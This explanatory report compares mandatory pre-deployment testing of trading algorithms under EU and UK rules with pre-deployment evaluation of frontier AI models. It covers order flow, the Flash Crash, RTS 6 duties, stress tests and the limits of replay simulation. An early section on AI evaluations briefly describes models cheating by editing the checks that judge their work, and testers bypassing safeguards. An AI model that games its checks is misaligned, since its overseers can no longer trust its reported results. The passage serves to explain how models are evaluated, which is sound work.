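# Mandatory testing of trading algorithms and its lessons for pre-deployment evaluation of AI models

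## What are trading-algorithm tests and AI evaluations, and why compare them?

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Professional trading without such programs is now the exception, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Since 3 January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade this way to test their programs before use and to assess their own compliance every year. The UK kept those duties after it left the EU. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also test them before release. Lawmakers have begun to make these tests, called pre-deployment evaluations, compulsory.

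The trading rules are several years older than the rules for AI evaluation. Supervisors have reviewed firms' tests, fined firms whose controls failed and published accounts of what went wrong. The supervisors' papers show what happens when the law requires private companies to test their own software, but to understand them, readers need to know roughly how an order travels.

### How an order reaches the market

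An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a financial instrument, often with a limit on the price. The instrument may be a share or a futures contract, which is an agreement to trade something on a later date at a price fixed now. The decision to trade comes before the order. A fund manager may decide to sell a million shares in one company, or a program may pick the trade from price data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, uses the term "investment decision algorithm" for a program that determines which instrument to buy or sell. Once the decision is made, an "order execution algorithm" determines how to carry it out.

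The order next enters the firm's order management system, which records it and checks it against the firm's limits. These automatic checks are called pre-trade controls. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) described such a system at Citigroup's UK trading subsidiary. The system, called PTE, applied both kinds of block and sent the orders that passed to CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system.

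An execution algorithm usually splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and spreads them over time. Anyone who offers a million shares at once will exhaust the buyers at the best price and then have to accept worse and worse ones. One common design, which the Citigroup trader used, aims at the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP: the total money paid for a company's shares during the day, divided by the number of shares traded. Suppose a tenth of the day's trading usually happens in the first half-hour. A VWAP algorithm with a million shares to sell will try to sell about 100,000 of them in that half-hour, perhaps a few hundred at a time, and will follow the usual pattern of trading until the close.

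A router then sends each child order to a trading venue, which is an exchange or similar platform that brings together orders from many firms. ESMA explains that under EU law, a router that only picks the venue does not count as algorithmic trading, but a "smart" router that also sets the price or quantity does. A trade is still algorithmic if a program sets the price and a trader then clicks to confirm. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided that no algorithm executes the trade.

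At many of the ten firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the internal gateway also blocked orders that breached a limit. Traders who are not members of a venue can trade on it through a member's connection, an arrangement the rules call direct electronic access. The member must then apply its own controls to the client's orders.

The venue's matching system keeps an order book, which lists all waiting offers to buy and all waiting offers to sell, each ranked by price. When a new order meets a price on the opposite side, the system pairs the two and a trade takes place. Otherwise the order waits in the book, where other traders can usually see it and its owner can cancel it.

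### What the rules try to prevent

Article 17 of the directive MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms that use trading programs to have systems that guard against erroneous orders, disorderly markets and market abuse.

An erroneous order is one that the firm did not mean to send. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares created a $444 billion basket through an input error, according to the FCA, which fined the bank.

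Market abuse includes manipulation, which a program can commit while working exactly as its designer intended. Michael Coscia, a US trader, wrote such a program and ran it on a London futures exchange for six weeks in 2011. The FCA's *Market Watch 44* (2013) describes the method, which traders call layering. The program placed a small order that Coscia wanted to trade, for example to buy, and then several much larger orders to sell. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and began to sell too, which filled the small order at a good price. The program immediately cancelled the large orders, then repeated the process in the other direction. One such cycle earned $340 in less than a second, and Coscia often ran the pattern hundreds of times a day. He made $279,920, largely at the expense of other automated traders, and the FCA fined him $903,176 in 2013.

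In a disorderly market, prices swing sharply for reasons that have little to do with the value of what people are trading. The modern history of mandatory testing for trading algorithms began with the best-known case of such a market.

### From the Flash Crash to RTS 6

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the fund used an execution algorithm whose only target was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When alarmed traders pass contracts back and forth more quickly, volume rises, and an algorithm of this kind sells faster even if no new buyers have arrived.

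In 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1%. By 2:45:28 waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number in the order book at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level, many of them for retail customers.

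The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Much of the public blamed high-frequency trading, a form of algorithmic trading in which firms enter and cancel large numbers of orders within tiny fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records that tied each trade to an account, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it. As the market thinned, these traders took the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders and so pushed the price along. Kirilenko and colleagues preferred that exchanges use short trading pauses more diligently. European lawmakers adopted both this remedy and a separate one, testing by the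 firms that write the algorithms.

Germany acted first. Its parliament passed a High-Frequency Trading Act on 28 February 2013, according to *High-frequency trading* (2013), a notice from BaFin, the federal financial supervisor. Despite the name, much of the Act applied to algorithmic trading of any speed. BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) shows that the Act named the same three harms that MiFID II would list a year later, and that it required firms to test systems fully and document every change to a trading algorithm. Exchanges had to take precautions, such as temporary halts, against violent price swings. Most of the Act took effect on 15 May 2013, and the firms' testing and control duties followed on 14 November.

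The German provisions resemble the EU text because they drew largely on the draft of MiFID II, as BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* explains. The EU adopted the directive in 2014 and left ESMA to draft the technical detail and the European Commission to turn the drafts into law. The Commission adopted RTS 7, which covers trading venues, on 14 July 2016 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, 2017), and RTS 6, which covers the firms, five days later. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) justifies RTS 6 on the broad ground that the risks of algorithmic trading can arise in any trading model that relies on electronic means. RTS 6 applied from 3 January 2018, more than seven and a half years after the Flash Crash.

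### Who supervises the firms

National authorities such as Germany's BaFin handle day-to-day supervision in the EU. ESMA drafts technical standards, coordinates joint reviews and publishes guidance. Its 2026 briefing is not binding, and ESMA (2026) announced it as a tool to align supervisory practices that had diverged between countries. In Germany, the federal states rather than BaFin supervise the stock exchanges, so a firm that trades by algorithm on one must also notify a state authority.

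In the UK, the FCA supervises the conduct of all regulated financial firms, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The UK has its own version of RTS 6 in domestic law (FCA glossary, *MiFID RTS 6*), and the PRA has separate Algorithmic Trading Rules. The PRA first enforced its rules in 2024, against Citigroup over a trading error, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA. The FCA fined the bank over the same error.

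Under RTS 6, a person designated by the firm's senior management, not the supervisor, authorises the use of each algorithm. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm must tell its supervisor that it trades by algorithm. The supervisor can require the firm, regularly or on request, to describe its strategies, limits and controls and to give details of its tests. For its 2025 review, the FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, the documents in which a firm judges and records its own compliance, then asked the firms for more data and met them.

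### What an AI evaluation is

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence. The same model can write software, answer medical questions, summarise contracts and, with the right tools, browse the web or operate other programs. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's output scores well on large quantities of text and tasks, rather than from instructions its developer wrote line by line. The developer therefore has to run experiments to find out what the finished model can do.

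A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of such experiments on a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, done before release. The developer runs most of them, but outside specialists and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test some models.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help a malicious user cause serious harm. Testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or ask it technical questions that someone trying to build a weapon would need to answer, and count its successes. Before testing, they often remove the model's tendency to refuse such requests so that they can find the upper limit of its ability.

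Tests of behaviour examine what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. A tester could ask it to repair a faulty program while leaving open an easy way to cheat, such as editing the check that decides whether the repair worked, and record how often the model cheats.

Safeguard tests examine how well trained refusals, filters that scan questions and answers, and account monitoring keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. Testers try to bypass these safeguards and record how much skill and time it takes to succeed.

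A good result on one of these is little evidence of how a model will do on the others. A model with strong hacking skills may refuse every request to use them, and a persistent attacker may get a model that behaves well in ordinary use to misbehave. Developers also interpret the results together, because weak safeguards matter far less on a model without dangerous capabilities.

### Why the comparison is worth making

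Both regimes require a private developer to test fast, complex software before use and show the results to a public body. This testing is hard to supervise because the developer knows the software far better than the official does, chooses much of the testing and has a commercial reason to finish quickly. Trading supervisors have dealt with this problem since 2018, and their experience is relevant to anyone who writes or enforces evaluation rules for AI.

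The case for testing in advance is also similar. The E-mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, too little time for an official to intervene, and much of the loss fell on people who had no part in the sell program. AI models can also act faster than people can check them, and can harm people who never chose to use them. A firm that does not bear all the harm from a failure tends to test less than the public would want, which is the usual argument for requiring tests by law.

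The two fields have begun to overlap. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a trading firm should consider new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. It also says that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA is writing about AI inside trading systems, so extending the comparison to frontier models is an inference from the two sets of rules. The inference has an obvious weakness, because a trading algorithm can only send, change or cancel orders, while a frontier model can produce almost anything a person could type.

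## What must a trading firm test before an algorithm goes live?

Under RTS 6, the firm that will use a trading algorithm designs the tests, runs them, judges the results and signs the release. In the EU and the UK, no public official has to review the algorithm before it trades live, whereas India requires prior approval. The European Commission gave firms duties, most of which they must repeat every year or whenever something important changes. The FCA last updated the UK's version of these duties on 23 October 2025.

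An invented example shows how the duties fit together. A bank with trading desks in London and Frankfurt wants a new program, Heron, for selling large blocks of shares. Heron is a VWAP algorithm whose one new feature is a machine-learning model that forecasts each morning how that day's volume will spread across the hours.

Heron falls under the testing rules because it sets the timing, price and size of orders. A program that only chose which shares to sell would be exempt if people carried out the sales by hand. The European Commission exempted such programs because it wanted the testing duties to depend on an algorithm's possible effect on the market. But if a machine-learning model's output helps set an order's price or timing, ESMA counts the activity as algorithmic trading even when the model sends no orders.

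The table lists the main duties in the order they appear in the regulation. The kill switch, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality", lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

| Duty (article of RTS 6) | Who does it | Who sees the result | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method and sign-off (5) | The firm's own staff; a person named by senior management signs | The firm, which keeps the records | A substantial update to the algorithm, or a substantial change to the trading system or to venue access |
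| Conformance test (6) | The firm, against the systems of the venue or of the member that provides access | The firm; a venue sends its report to nobody else | A first connection, a material change at the venue, or a material update to the algorithm |
| Tests in a separate environment (7) | The firm, in its own test environment or one from a venue, access provider or vendor | The firm; the venue receives only a declaration | The same events as for Article 5 |
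| Controlled deployment (8) | The firm, which sets limits before launch | The firm | Each new deployment, including an old algorithm on a new venue |
| Self-assessment and validation (9) | Risk management writes the report; internal audit checks it | Senior management, which approves it; compliance staff learn of any deficiencies | Every year |
| Stress test (10) | The firm | The readers of the self-assessment, which includes the test | Every year |
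| Kill switch (12) | The firm | Compliance staff, who have access to the switch or to the people who hold it | The yearly stress test |
| Pre-trade controls (15) | The firm, automatically, on every order | Risk management, which verifies any exception | The yearly stress test |
| Real-time monitoring (16) | The trader in charge and an independent risk control function | The same two; supervisors and venues can reach the monitoring staff at any time | Continuous while the firm is sending orders |

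### From first code to sign-off

Before using Heron, the bank needs a written method for developing and testing it. The method covers design, performance, record-keeping and approval, and assigns staff and responsibilities. It must ensure that Heron does not behave in unintended ways, that it complies with the bank's other duties under RTS 6, and that it works with the rules and systems of each exchange it uses. Heron must not contribute to disorderly trading, it must keep working in a stressed market, and staff must be able to switch it off when necessary.

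Article 7 requires the bank to do most of this testing in an environment used only for development and testing, separate from the live systems that route orders, receive prices and control risk. The usual method is simulation testing, which means running an algorithm against recorded or artificial market data. Heron's testers might replay an ordinary day and then a day on which prices fell 8% in an hour, to see whether Heron sells faster as panicked trading pushes up volume, as the sell program did in the Flash Crash of 2010.

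ESMA writes that the testing requirements lay down in detail what a firm must test and how. They do this for the stress test, which has a formula, but not for the behavioural tests. Articles 5 and 7 set no minimum number of scenarios, no list of past crashes to replay and no pass mark. The bank decides how bad the simulated day should be and what Heron may do in it. ESMA accepts that the scope, frequency and intensity of testing vary significantly across the industry, and that a firm with highly complex strategies may need to test more.

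The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Algorithmic trading* (2018) fills some of these gaps for banks and the largest investment firms in the UK. This supervisory statement, SS5/18, took effect on 30 June 2018. It sets out what the regulator expects of firms already subject to its rules, and also covers products outside the main regime, such as spot foreign exchange (currency bought and sold for near-immediate delivery).

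Articles 5 to 7 of RTS 6 do not rule out testing by the programmers who wrote the code, but SS5/18 calls for a competent team that took no part in the development. The testers must also document any material differences between the test environment and the live one. For example, if Heron's test data arrives more slowly than live prices would, the record should show it so that later readers know how far to trust the results.

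The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects each algorithm to have named owners accountable for its use and performance. The trading desk, risk management and the other control functions must each consider and sign off the risks in their own field, under both normal and "severe but plausible" conditions. A regional variation counts as a new algorithm. If the Frankfurt desk wants a version of Heron for German shares, that version needs its own tests and approval.

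The last step is the signature of the person whom senior management has named, the only approval that Heron needs under RTS 6.

### Testing at the exchange

Simulation shows how Heron trades, but not whether an exchange's computers will handle its messages correctly. The bank checks this through conformance testing, in which it connects Heron to the exchange's test system and checks that it interacts with the matching system as intended and processes incoming data properly.

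RTS 7, the European Commission's rules for trading venues, contains a longer list of checks. Heron has to submit, change and cancel orders. The test also covers a lost connection, a failed price feed, a member reaching its message limit, and a share that stops trading and restarts. The exchange must offer a sample from every class of instrument traded there, provide staff who know the system, and require its members to use the test facility. If the exchange later makes a material change to its systems, the bank must test again even if Heron has not changed.

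The exchange must also provide a place to test for disorderly trading. This can be a simulator that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including in disorder, or a set of test symbols, which are dummy instruments used only for testing. For these tests, though, members may use other facilities. The bank has to certify that it has tested Heron against disorderly conditions and explain how. Under a recital to RTS 7, exchanges do not have to validate the testing method or its outcome. In practice, the exchange can check Heron's messages itself but may rely on the bank's certification for Heron's trading behaviour.

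Exchanges have other ways to protect themselves. They assess firms before admitting them, carry out a risk-based assessment of members every year, and can suspend a member or end its membership. Each exchange also limits how many orders a member can send per second, runs its own checks on price, value and volume, and can cancel a member's waiting orders, for instance when erroneous duplicates fill the order book. An exchange can do all of this without examining the logic of a particular algorithm.

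### The first live orders

Article 8 requires the bank to set limits before launch on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of venues. The European Commission asked for cautious limits and closer monitoring, even for an algorithm that already works well on another venue. The bank might start by letting Heron trade shares in 20 large companies on one exchange, with no order above £50,000, no more than 5,000 orders a day and a total position of at most £1 million.

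The regulation does not set a minimum length for this pilot or a standard for ending it, so the bank could raise the limits after a day or a month.

The articles on the kill switch, pre-trade controls and monitoring come later in RTS 6, but the bank needs all three before Heron sends its first live order. Article 15 lists the pre-trade controls:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
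- Maximum values and maximum volumes stop orders that are unusually large in money or in number of shares.
- Message limits stop a program from flooding the order book with orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run and disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The kill switch must be able to cancel any or all of the bank's waiting orders, on any or all venues, immediately. To cancel only some orders, the bank has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each one. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that someone must restart trading by hand, that the written procedure must name the people with authority to do so, and that the bank should periodically check how fast the switch works. Speed matters because the switch cannot undo trades that have already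 taken place.

The trader in charge monitors Heron while it trades, and so does a risk function that does not report to that trader. ESMA does not count the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and says an IT department lacks the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and split orders

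The terms "hard block" and "soft block" come from industry practice and do not appear in RTS 6. ESMA defined them in its 2026 briefing. Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them.

A limit is a hard block only if the trading desk cannot override it. Traders must not be able to get past it by changing its settings or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, even with a colleague's consent. The firm must review the limit thoroughly before changing it, and risk management and compliance staff must take part in any change. In exceptional circumstances, Article 15 lets a firm release a blocked order for one specific trade, provided that risk management verifies the decision and a designated person authorises it.

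A soft block has a lower threshold. ESMA recommends making traders do something active, such as retyping the order details, before they can dismiss its warning. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading. The firm sets both thresholds. After Heron's pilot, the bank might set a warning at £5 million and an absolute limit at £20 million.

These limits can miss a large mistake if the bank applies them only to child orders. Suppose a client wants to sell a million shares at £4 each, and Heron splits this £4 million parent order into child orders of 500 shares, worth £2,000 each. If a trader types two extra zeros, the parent order becomes 100 million shares, worth £400 million, but each of the 200,000 child orders is still worth £2,000. A limit on child orders alone would let them all through, while a limit on the parent order would stop the mistake before Heron sends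 anything.

Now suppose the trader types the order correctly, but a bug makes Heron send each child order twice. The parent order and each child order are within their limits, yet Heron will sell two million shares instead of one. The firm can catch this only by comparing the running total of child orders with the size of the parent. ESMA expects firms to check the parent, each child and the cumulative total, and gives loops in execution algorithms as the reason for the last check.

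ESMA also expects firms to test the controls themselves before first use, after a major change to an algorithm that contains them, after an incident that suggests a control may have failed, and after a market change that could make a control ineffective. RTS 6 itself requires only that the controls withstand the yearly stress test.

### The yearly review and the doubling rule

Each year the firm must review its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, along with its governance, its arrangements for handling disruptions and its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. Risk management writes the validation report with help from technical staff. Internal audit, if the firm has one, then examines the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy any deficiencies. Article 9 does not provide for an outside reviewer. Trading venues, by contrast, must have an independent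 assessor or a separate department evaluate their systems' performance and capacity each year.

ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in their self-assessment, state whether they consider themselves compliant with each relevant article, and clearly explain their overall verdict. An annex to the regulation lists features of a firm's business, which ESMA says firms should use to judge how large and complex their trading is, not treat as requirements.

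The stress test is part of this review, and Article 10 supplies its formula. The bank takes the highest number of messages that it sent and received during the previous six months and doubles it. If the highest count was 40 million messages, on a volatile day in June, the calculation is:

2 × 40 million = 80 million messages

Trades follow the same rule, so a peak of 1.5 million trades calls for a test with 3 million. The systems must keep running under the load, and the kill switch, pre-trade controls and monitoring must still work. For example, the bank has to know that a limit will still stop a bad order while 80 million messages pass through. ESMA concedes that the trade test is harder to carry out than the message test, because it runs from the creation of an order to post-trade processing. It asks for "a reasonable level of assurance".

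One of the formula's two weak points is its six-month window. Suppose a market panic in January brought 90 million messages and the bank runs its test in September. January falls outside the window, so the June peak still sets the load at 80 million, less than the bank has already had to handle.

Article 10 also doesn't specify a unit of time. A trading day of eight and a half hours has 30,600 seconds, so 80 million messages spread evenly come to about 2,600 a second. Real messages arrive in bursts. If the busiest second of that June day carried 50,000 messages, a test that doubled the burst would need 100,000 a second, about 38 times the even rate. A bank could run 80 million messages through its systems evenly over a day and meet the article's wording, but learn little about how they handle a burst.

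The European Commission's rule for exchanges in RTS 7 avoids the second problem and largely avoids the first. It requires an exchange to handle twice the highest number of messages per second it has received in the past five years. An exchange whose busiest second since 2021 carried 300,000 messages must be able to handle 600,000 per second.

### When a change means new tests

Trading firms adjust their programs constantly, and testing before release achieves little if a firm can change the program freely afterwards. RTS 6 therefore requires new testing after a "substantial update" or "material change", and a record of what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The regulation does not define either phrase.

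ESMA treats the two as the same thing: any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, system or strategy. It suggests that firms consider new tests after changes of these types:

- the logic that sets price, timing or quantity
- the way the program splits and routes orders
- the instruments, venues or asset classes in which it trades
- risk controls, such as thresholds and alerts
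- outside suppliers, data feeds and trading systems
- machine-learning components, including by retraining

On this reading, the bank has reason to consider new tests when Heron's pilot ends, because it will raise thresholds and add shares and perhaps venues. But ESMA presents the list only as good practice, and the firm is the first to judge whether a change is material.

In a 2018 statement, the Prudential Regulation Authority told firms not to break a significant change into smaller pieces that each receive less rigorous testing than the whole would have. Otherwise, a firm could avoid a full test by splitting up the change.

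The same thing can happen by accident, through the small recalibrations that ESMA warns about. Suppose the bank recalibrates Heron every month, each time letting it trade 5% faster than before. If Heron's ceiling starts at 10% of market volume, it rises to 10.5% after one month and to 10% × 1.05¹², or about 18%, after twelve. Heron can now take nearly twice the share of the market that its testers approved, though no single change was big enough to prompt a test.

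ESMA asks firms to manage this risk but does not prescribe a method. The bank would do better to compare each version with the last one that went through full testing than with the one just before it. The difference from the last fully tested version passes 20% in the fourth month, so a rule such as "test again at 20%" would trigger a new full test. If the bank compares each version only with the one before, it will never see a change of more than 5%.

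### Machine learning and bought-in software

Heron's forecasting model raises a further difficulty, because neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA therefore applies two existing RTS 6 requirements to it. Firms must complete a yearly self-assessment, and ESMA says supervisors should check how firms have taken their use of AI into account in it. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. From this ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

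A compliance officer could understand in general how Heron's forecast works, including what data goes in and how Heron uses the result, even if nobody at the bank could explain why the model expected heavy trading at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday. Article 2 seems to require the first kind of knowledge, but it is doubtful that the article also requires the second, and a non-binding briefing cannot settle the matter.

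ESMA's advice on limits is more practical. It says some firms now use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. It advises firms to design their pre-trade controls for the full range of signals that could arrive. If Heron's model forecast that 90% of the day's volume would occur in the next five minutes, for example, Heron would try to sell almost the whole order at once. A cap on the speed of selling would prevent this whatever the forecast was, so the bank would not have to understand the forecast.

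The AI Act may also apply to the trading system itself, and ESMA expects firms that use such systems to build the Act's requirements into their governance of algorithms. The Act's list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review, so trading could still be added.

Suppose the bank later replaces its own forecasting model with one from a software company. ESMA suggests new tests after such a change of supplier. The bank remains fully responsible for compliance, and Article 4 requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation of the product to meet that responsibility. ESMA wants the contract to give the bank access to data, records and test documents, and the power to suspend the software without the supplier's consent. If the bank cannot check a technical requirement itself, it can have the supplier promise compliance in the contract, but the supervisor will still hold the bank responsible.

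### What reaches the supervisor

Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm to notify its supervisor that it trades by algorithm, but not to notify it of each new algorithm. If the bank gave this notice years ago, the article does not require another for Heron.

After that, firms provide information mainly when a supervisor asks for it. Under the FCA's *MAR 7A.3 Requirements for algorithmic trading* (2018), a firm has 14 days from receiving a request to supply the descriptions and test details that Article 17 covers, along with evidence that its controls meet the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority can ask for two inventories. One lists every algorithm with its owner, approval date and any restrictions on its use. The other lists every risk control with its current setting and the people who may change it. Supervisors can learn a great deal from these documents if they know what to request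 and what to look for.

Suspicions of market abuse are an exception. Article 13 of RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance of all their trading for signs of manipulation. Compliance staff must act on any suspicious case they find, which can mean reporting it to the exchange or the supervisor. The supervisor may therefore learn, without asking, that Heron appears to have manipulated a price. The testing articles contain no similar requirement for the bank to report that Heron failed a simulation, or that it passed only after the testers chose an easier scenario.

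The FCA's 2025 review found shortcomings in firms' testing and deployment of trading algorithms, among other areas, according to *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* by the law firm Linklaters.

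## What kinds of failure can these tests detect?

Conformance tests detect faults in the messages between an algorithm and a venue. Stress tests detect systems that are too slow for heavy traffic, and simulations detect bad decisions on whatever market data the testers supply. All three are poor at detecting harm that arises only when other traders react to the algorithm. Such harm occurred on 6 May 2010, when a program sold faster and faster as buyers left the market.

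### Messages and capacity

Suppose Heron, the invented share-selling program from the previous section, sends cancellations in a format that the exchange rejects. The old order stays in the book while Heron sends a replacement, so the bank may sell the same shares twice. A tester can find this fault in minutes with a conformance test, by cancelling one order in the exchange's test system and checking whether it has gone. A version of Heron that sold ten times too many shares would still pass the test, provided each order had the right format.

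*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on interviews in 2021 with 19 people who worked in the UK industry or supervised it. One senior manager said that relying on a venue's conformance tests "would just tick boxes", and that their own firm tested to a much higher standard. Firms that check their clients' algorithms have a harder job, because clients guard their code as intellectual property and there is often too much of it to read. One interviewee who had spent much of their career in algorithmic compliance could not read code.

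A stress test can reveal a different kind of fault. Suppose that during a busy minute Heron's price feed carries 1,000 messages a second, but the software can process only 900. After 60 seconds, 6,000 messages are waiting and Heron is trading on prices that are six seconds old. The bank will discover this if its test messages arrive at the rate real ones do in such a minute. It will not discover whether Heron's orders make sense, because a system can handle twice its usual traffic even if every order in that traffic is a mistake.

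FIA EPTA (2021), an association of 30 firms that trade with their own money, called the prescribed stress test "somewhat artificial" and wanted firms to choose their own tests. That would let careful firms replace the rule's arbitrary load with a realistic scenario, but it would also let careless firms choose an easy one.

### Recorded prices do not react

Most simulations replay recorded market data, so the algorithm receives the orders and prices of some past day as if they were arriving now.

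*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an order book that shows what a good replay can and cannot do. Sellers offer 200 shares each at $585.94, $585.98 and $586.10, and the next offer is at $586.89. An algorithm that buys 600 shares pays an average of $586.01, and the best remaining offer becomes $586.89. The replay includes this direct effect. But the next sell orders in the recording may well arrive at the old prices, because the sellers who sent them that day never saw anybody buy 600 shares. If they do, the algorithm can keep buying 600 shares at a time at about $586.01, whereas live sellers would probably have noticed the purchases and raised their prices.

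Balch and colleagues, most of whom worked at the bank J.P. Morgan, measured the difference. They took an hour of recorded exchange messages, 86,615 in all, and inserted a purchase twice the size of the best offer at a different moment in each of 100 runs. On average the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. After 100 sales of the same relative size, it returned to that path and stayed there.

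They then built an artificial market of 100 simple programs that traded at random times on rough estimates of a share's value. One large order took everything on offer within 1% of the best price. They ran each market twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without it, so any difference in price came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level, partly because the other programs held different numbers of shares after the order and so valued an additional share differently.

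The orders in the two experiments differed in size, so the results are not directly comparable. Balch and colleagues also admit that nobody can be certain which method is closer to reality, since nobody can rerun a real morning without the order. But they note that the lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better.

The weakness matters most for an algorithm that sells when prices fall. Suppose a program sells 100 shares for every cent the price drops, and the recording contains a single drop of 10 cents. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about how far each sale of 100 shares lowers the price once other traders have reacted.

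| Setting | Lasting effect of selling 100 shares | Total fall in price | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | 10 cents | 1,000 |
| Live market with many buyers | 0.5 cents | 20 cents | 2,000 |
| Live market with few buyers | 1.2 cents | No limit | Everything the program holds |

With many buyers, selling the first 1,000 shares lowers the price another 5 cents, which causes the sale of 500 more shares and a fall of 2.5 cents, and so on until the falls add up to 20 cents. With few buyers, the falls grow from 10 cents to 12 to 14.4. After four rounds of selling, the price is down 74 cents and the program is selling more each round. The replay produces the same reassuring result for both markets.

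A small live pilot might not expose the problem either. If the firm ran the program at a tenth of its size in the market with few buyers, the 10-cent drop would grow to only 11.4 cents, which nobody would notice among ordinary price movements. The spiral would begin only when the firm raised the limits.

According to *LOB-Bench* (2025), testing on replayed market data is safe enough for small orders spaced well apart, but not for large or frequent ones. Researchers still accept this limitation. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) describes tests on replayed data that leave out how other traders adjust their quotes. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the recorded traders do not change their prices or withdraw in response to the tested programs, and the only participant that adapts to the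 programs is one the researchers added.

*Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests an execution algorithm on recorded trading in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the Flash Crash. Its simulator fills the algorithm's orders as though they had taken no trades away from anyone else. The paper calls this assumption mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%. The sell program in the 2010 crash aimed for 9%. These figures suggest that tests on recorded trading may become unreliable at about the size where an algorithm becomes dangerous.

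### Simulated markets that react

The obvious remedy is to test the algorithm in a market that responds to it. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) treats the ability to place orders and observe the market's response as a core requirement. In queue-reactive models, a well-known family of simulators, the rates of new orders, cancellations and trades depend on how many orders are already waiting at each price. In the original version, a large order moves the price while it is being executed but has no influence on the book after it finishes, so a tester would still miss any lasting effect.

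Newer models simulate price responses better. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) uses a neural network that also considers whether recent trading has leaned towards buying or selling. This addition made the simulated price response more realistic when the researchers split an order into ten pieces sent 30 seconds apart.

Simulators that contain many separate trading programs are notoriously hard to calibrate, according to *LOB-Bench*, meaning it is difficult to set the programs so that the artificial market behaves like a real one. An algorithm might crash the artificial market because the other programs react more strongly than real traders would, or pass because they react less strongly. A crash in such a simulator is therefore a reason to investigate, and a pass is weaker evidence than it looks.

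Some companies sell tests of this type. Exactpro's *Reference Test Harness* connects the trading system under test to an exchange's matching engine and adds competing algorithms to imitate market impact. TraderServe, a British software company, has offered an interactive platform since the early 2010s. In its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper* (2021), sent to ESMA, the company argued that replay can never be enough to show whether an algorithm contributes to disorder. It had found that even seemingly harmless algorithms could be drawn into disorder when buyers or sellers suddenly vanished or a hostile algorithm was active. TraderServe had a commercial interest in saying so, but the experiment by Balch and colleagues supports its point about replay.

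TraderServe also said that firms underused such platforms because many had not understood the duty to test for disorder. It said many were also unaware that they had to certify these tests to each exchange, because that duty appears in RTS 7 and not in RTS 6.

### Faults that appear once in 10,000 hours

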